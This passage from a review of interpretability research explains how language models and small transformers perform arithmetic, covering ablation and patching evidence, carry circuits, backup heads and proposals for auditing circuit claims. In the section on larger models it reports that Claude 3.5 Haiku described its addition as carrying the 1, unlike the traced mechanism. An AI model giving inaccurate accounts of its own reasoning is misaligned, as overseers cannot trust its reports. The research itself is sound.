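Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 is also a useful test, because losing three heads out of 1,024 is less likely to disable the whole model. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, the model then failed 37% of 43 prompts that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. On similar questions about dates, it failed 24% of 41 prompts, compared with 9%. This is arguably better evidence that the heads contribute to these tasks, although Lan and colleagues consider it weaker because the effects are smaller. It still lacks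 a comparison with removing heads that matter for something else.

The evidence that digits and Spanish number words share a circuit is thin, because Lan and colleagues tested only two Spanish number sequences. Removing head 16.0 or 20.17 alone broke "uno dos tres", but breaking "seis siete ocho" required removing a larger set of heads. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) builds on the finding that the circuit is shared.

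A component can belong to two circuits because the tasks share an algorithm or because nearly every task needs that component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this problem and names the sequence study as an example. In its experiments, circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. A shared head or MLP is therefore poor evidence of a shared algorithm unless the tasks also share the same neurons.

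### Base-10 addition for months and days

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide neuron-level evidence in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Lan and colleagues had speculated that a model might turn months into numbers, add them and turn the result back into a month. Feucht and colleagues found much the same process, in which the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

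To show this, they identified a small part of the residual stream that carries the answer and copied it between prompts. Copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month prompts, the model gave the predicted sum (or the sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time, and never a month. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question produced "February". These interventions are more informative than ablation because they change the answer to a value predicted in advance, which general damage would not do.

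The addition takes place mainly in the MLP of layer 18. The number of months to add reaches the last position around layer 15, and only attention heads can carry it there. Then 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, combine it with the starting month. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. All the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28, except one that mattered only for hours.

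The neurons work in groups, each tracking the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the cycle of 10 gives 4 and the cycle of 2 gives "even". There is no cycle of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays, so the model first reaches 14 and then has to convert it. This conversion often fails, and the model got only 55% of month questions right when the sum went past December, compared with 100% when it did not. When it answered a month question wrongly, copying the internal result into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

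This is good evidence that one model uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count forward through months. It does not confirm the circuit that Lan and colleagues proposed, because Feucht and colleagues studied a different model and a different task, adding a stated number rather than continuing a sequence. They also did not study how the model turns the sum back into a month.

### Auditing circuit claims

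Barez and Michael Lan have since argued for more systematic checks on findings like these in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ACL conference. The paper opens with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

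The position paper proposes a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a study after publication and post replications, negative results and small follow-up experiments. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would track which evidence each claim depends on and flag claims that relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. The platform does not yet have a community of users.

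Its sample criteria for circuits show where the 2024 sequence study is strong and where it is weak. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, and the GPT-2 circuits keep about 80% of it. A study should include negative controls. The GPT-2 experiments use the circuit from the unrelated task as one, but the Llama experiments use only random heads. An explanation should also hold when several components are removed at once, since others may compensate. This matters here because removing head 9.1 from the circuit has a different effect from removing it from the intact model.

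A stricter requirement is that two analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit evidence does not yet meet this standard, as it would need to if companies filed it to explain their systems under the EU's AI Act. In the sequence study, several circuits performed about equally well, which is some cause for concern, but most of them contained the same important heads, which is somewhat reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also calls for standardised evaluation and proposes a five-dimension framework for judging such claims.

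## How small transformers add and subtract

Llama's addition circuit is hard to isolate because the model also learned many other tasks. Quirke and Barez instead trained a small transformer only to add two five-digit numbers. It has one layer, with three attention heads and an MLP. They presented the work in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### Why the model works from left to right

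Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes its answer from left to right. People usually add the units first, because carries move from right to left, but the model has to write the highest digit before any other. That digit can depend on the very last pair: 55555 + 44445 is 100000, while 55555 + 44444 is 099999. (The model always writes six digits.)

There are 10 billion possible questions and training covered about 1.8 million, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Quirke and Barez ablated one token position at a time to locate the calculation. Ablating positions before the equals sign had no effect. The model does the whole calculation at six positions, starting with the equals sign, and each position mainly affects one answer digit. For example, when they disabled every head at the second of these positions, 97 answers had only the second digit wrong, while the next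 most common error pattern occurred 7 times.

### How it builds one digit

At each position, the three heads attend to three neighbouring digit pairs. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the proposed calculation is:

| Component | Digit pair | Possible outputs | Output for 147 + 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third head | Hundreds (1 + 2) | Last digit of the sum, 0–9 | 3 |
| Second head | Tens (4 + 5) | Carry, sum of exactly 9, or neither | Sum of 9 |
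| First head | Units (7 + 5) | Carry or no carry | Carry |
| MLP | – | Answer digit, 0–9 | 4 |

A pair of digits that sums to 9 needs its own signal because it produces a carry only if it receives one. Here the units produce a carry, the tens pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 3 + 1 = 4.

The heads' outputs can combine in 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 ways, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They argue that the MLP is large enough to do this, but say they "haven't proven this experimentally." In a second model, trained from a different random seed, they found that removing the MLP at one position damages the digit computed there. The MLP is therefore necessary, but it could be combining the heads' outputs in some way other than memorisation.

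The evidence for the heads comes partly from ablation. On questions without carries, removing the first or second head raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while removing the third raised it to 3.7. A loss of 0.05 means that the model typically gives the correct digit a probability of about 95%, and a loss of 3.7 means about 2%. An appendix gives different figures, but there too only one head has a large effect. This is good evidence that one head adds the digit pair, but it reveals little about the other two, since questions without carries do not need them. The evidence for the carry heads comes more from where they attend and from ablations in the second model.

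### Carries that pass through several 9s

This account implies that the model should fail when a carry has to pass through two or more digit pairs that sum to 9, and Quirke and Barez confirmed that it does. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry from the units has to pass through the tens and the hundreds. To get the thousands digit, the model reads the thousands, hundreds and tens pairs. The tens pair sums to 9, so the first head outputs "no carry", and the carry from the units never reaches the thousands.

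More training on these questions would probably not have fixed this. Quirke and Barez had already made them more common in the training data, and later adding even more, or using four or five attention heads, did not lower the loss of a one-layer model.

The published accounts conflict on shorter carries. The ICLR paper describes a model that can pass a carry through a single 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100. The July 2026 revision of the follow-up paper describes the one-layer model as using only digit sums and simple carries, and gives its answer to 555 + 446 as 0901. That answer fits a model that cannot pass a carry through even one 9, whereas the ICLR paper's procedure would give 0001.

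The error rate supports the ICLR paper's account. On random five-digit questions, a model limited to simple carries would get about 17% wrong, while one that could pass a carry through one 9 but not two would get about 1.35% wrong. The one-layer model retrained for the follow-up failed 12,621 times in a million, or 1.26%.

### A carry with three values

The follow-up first appeared as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) and was later retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The smallest model that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each. One such model answered a million five-digit questions without error.

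Its method depends on giving each digit pair one of three carry values:

$$c_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the pair sums to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if it sums to exactly 9} \\ 0 & \text{if it sums to 8 or less} \end{cases}$$

$U$ stands for "uncertain", since the carry then depends on the digits to the right. A simple rule combines the value of a higher pair, $a$, with the value of the pair or pairs below it, $b$:

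$$\text{combine}(a, b) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is 0 or 1} \\ b & \text{if } a = U \end{cases}$$

In 555 + 448, the hundreds pair sums to 9, so its value is $U$. The tens pair also sums to 9, so combining the two still gives $U$. The units pair sums to 13, so its value is 1, and combining it with the others gives 1. The model can now write the first digit, 1, before any of the others. The hundreds and tens each receive a carry, so both become 9 + 1 = 10 and leave a 0. The units leave a 3, and the answer is 1003.

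The two-layer model starts earlier than the one-layer model. In a five-digit example, it begins classifying digit pairs while it is still reading the second number, and it has combined all five by the equals sign. For several heads, the outputs fall into three clusters that match the values 0, 1 and $U$.

An MLP in the last layer then combines the carry with the digit sum. Quirke and colleagues varied the carry signal gradually and found that the MLP's output changes in a step. The task requires a step because a carry must change the answer by exactly one or not at all.

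### The same circuit in 27 models

The July 2026 revision covers 46 models: 16 that add, 7 that subtract and 23 "mixed" models that do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. Two of the 29 only subtract. The other 27 handle numbers of 5 to 13 digits and share the same basic circuit, with parts that add digit pairs, classify carries and combine the results. They differ in which head does which job, how many spare heads they have and when the final carry becomes available.

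The evidence for this is uneven. Quirke and colleagues ran detailed activation-patching tests on four models, two that only add and two that both add and subtract. For the others, they relied on ablation and an automated search for heads that attend to the right digits. Even in the four models, they did not establish that any single head selects the digit pair that decides a carry.

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether the components on their map were sufficient for addition, since a circuit can consist of necessary components and still be incomplete. They kept only the components on the map and disabled everything else. They counted a head or MLP at one token position as a node, which gives 152 nodes in the five-digit addition model. Accuracy was 0.94 with only the 48 nodes on the map, compared with 0.00 for a random set of nodes. The map therefore contains most of what the model needs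 to add, though the remaining errors suggest that it leaves something out.

### Heads that matter only as a group

The same test exposed a larger gap in the map of the mixed models. With only the mapped nodes left, the models still chose the right operation but got particular digits wrong in subtraction. The map lacked some last-layer heads that deliver borrows, the subtraction equivalent of carries. Quirke and colleagues had missed these heads because they built the map by removing one node at a time, and removing any one of the heads had almost no effect when the others could perform the same function.

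Restoring about ten of these nodes raised subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94, while restoring random nodes had little effect until about 80 were restored. In the six-digit mixed model, three heads together deliver the borrow. Patching all three changed the answer digit every time, but patching any one rarely did. The MLP's threshold may be part of the reason, as two heads could supply enough signal to cross it without the third. In an eight-digit mixed model, a single head delivers the borrow. These results come from one training run per model.

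The same problem occurs outside arithmetic. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation can find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence. Removing heads one at a time separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the three main heads first, then looking for heads that had become important, raised the score to 0.941.

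Not every head that seems to compensate is a spare. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that some heads in that circuit already work against the main heads in the intact model, which can look like repair when the main heads are removed. The borrow heads look like true spares, because patching them at the same time changes the digit as predicted.

### Reusing addition for subtraction

Borrows work much like carries. When the answer is positive, a digit pair needs a borrow if the upper digit is smaller and does not if it is larger. If the digits are equal, whether the pair needs a borrow depends on the pairs to its right.

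To see whether a model would reuse its addition circuit, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger, untrained one and taught it both addition and subtraction. In one example, the new model used 48 of the inserted nodes. Addition used 42 of them, subtraction with a positive answer 40, and subtraction with a negative answer 29. A head that had only added digit pairs typically also learned to compute the differences for both kinds of subtraction, and other components selected the right result. Models trained from scratch on both operations also shared nodes, so the copied weights do not explain the sharing.

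Larger models seem to separate addition and subtraction more. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the MLP neurons that matter for each digit position and found that the circuits for the two operations were largely distinct. This may not conflict with the result from Quirke and colleagues, who treat a whole MLP at one position as a single node. Two operations could share that node while using different neurons inside it.

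### How larger models add

Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm transfers to large language models. They studied models that have about 10 million parameters and do only arithmetic, and they cite evidence that frontier models add differently.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these point to 95, with no explicit carry from the units to the tens. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

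The researchers also tested the look-up directly by replacing the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9" in an academic citation where the model was about to write the year 1995. The prediction changed to 1998. The look-up table that Quirke and Barez proposed for their MLP has no comparable test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, where single MLP neurons track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum.

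Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The models represent a number partly as positions on dials with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by turning the dials. On the dial of 10, for example, starting at 6 and turning by 9 ends at 5. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, a few heads move the two numbers to the last token position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then build the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. How the MLPs combine the two numbers remains unknown. Each of these numbers is a single token in GPT-J, so the model never has to predict a carry from digits it hasn't written yet.

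Models that write one digit at a time do face that problem. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that the language models Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B seem to look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so a model that ignores the units has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. On question sets built to separate the cases, both models made most of their first-digit errors when the tens summed to 9.

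Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that a model looking one digit ahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases. The prediction should be about 95%, so the specially built questions are better evidence than the match in overall accuracy.

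A newer model, Qwen3-4B, appears to take all the lower digits into account, but imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave it sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that its internal state varies smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. This is the sum of the lower digit columns, each scaled by its place value:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

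Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one place to the right, $r_2$ the sum two places to the right, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the carry. For the first digit of 555 + 448, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, so the carry is 1. For 555 + 444 it is 0.999, so the carry is 0. A small error in the model's estimate could therefore change the carry, and Wen and colleagues found that mistakes cluster near the values where the carry changes. Their evidence that the model rounds this quantity is less direct, because a pattern can be readable in a model's internal state without the model using it.

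The small addition models may use a similar code. Quirke and colleagues found that the internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" are closer together in models that handle 10 to 13 digits than in models for shorter numbers. This would happen if each digit counted for a tenth of the one before it.
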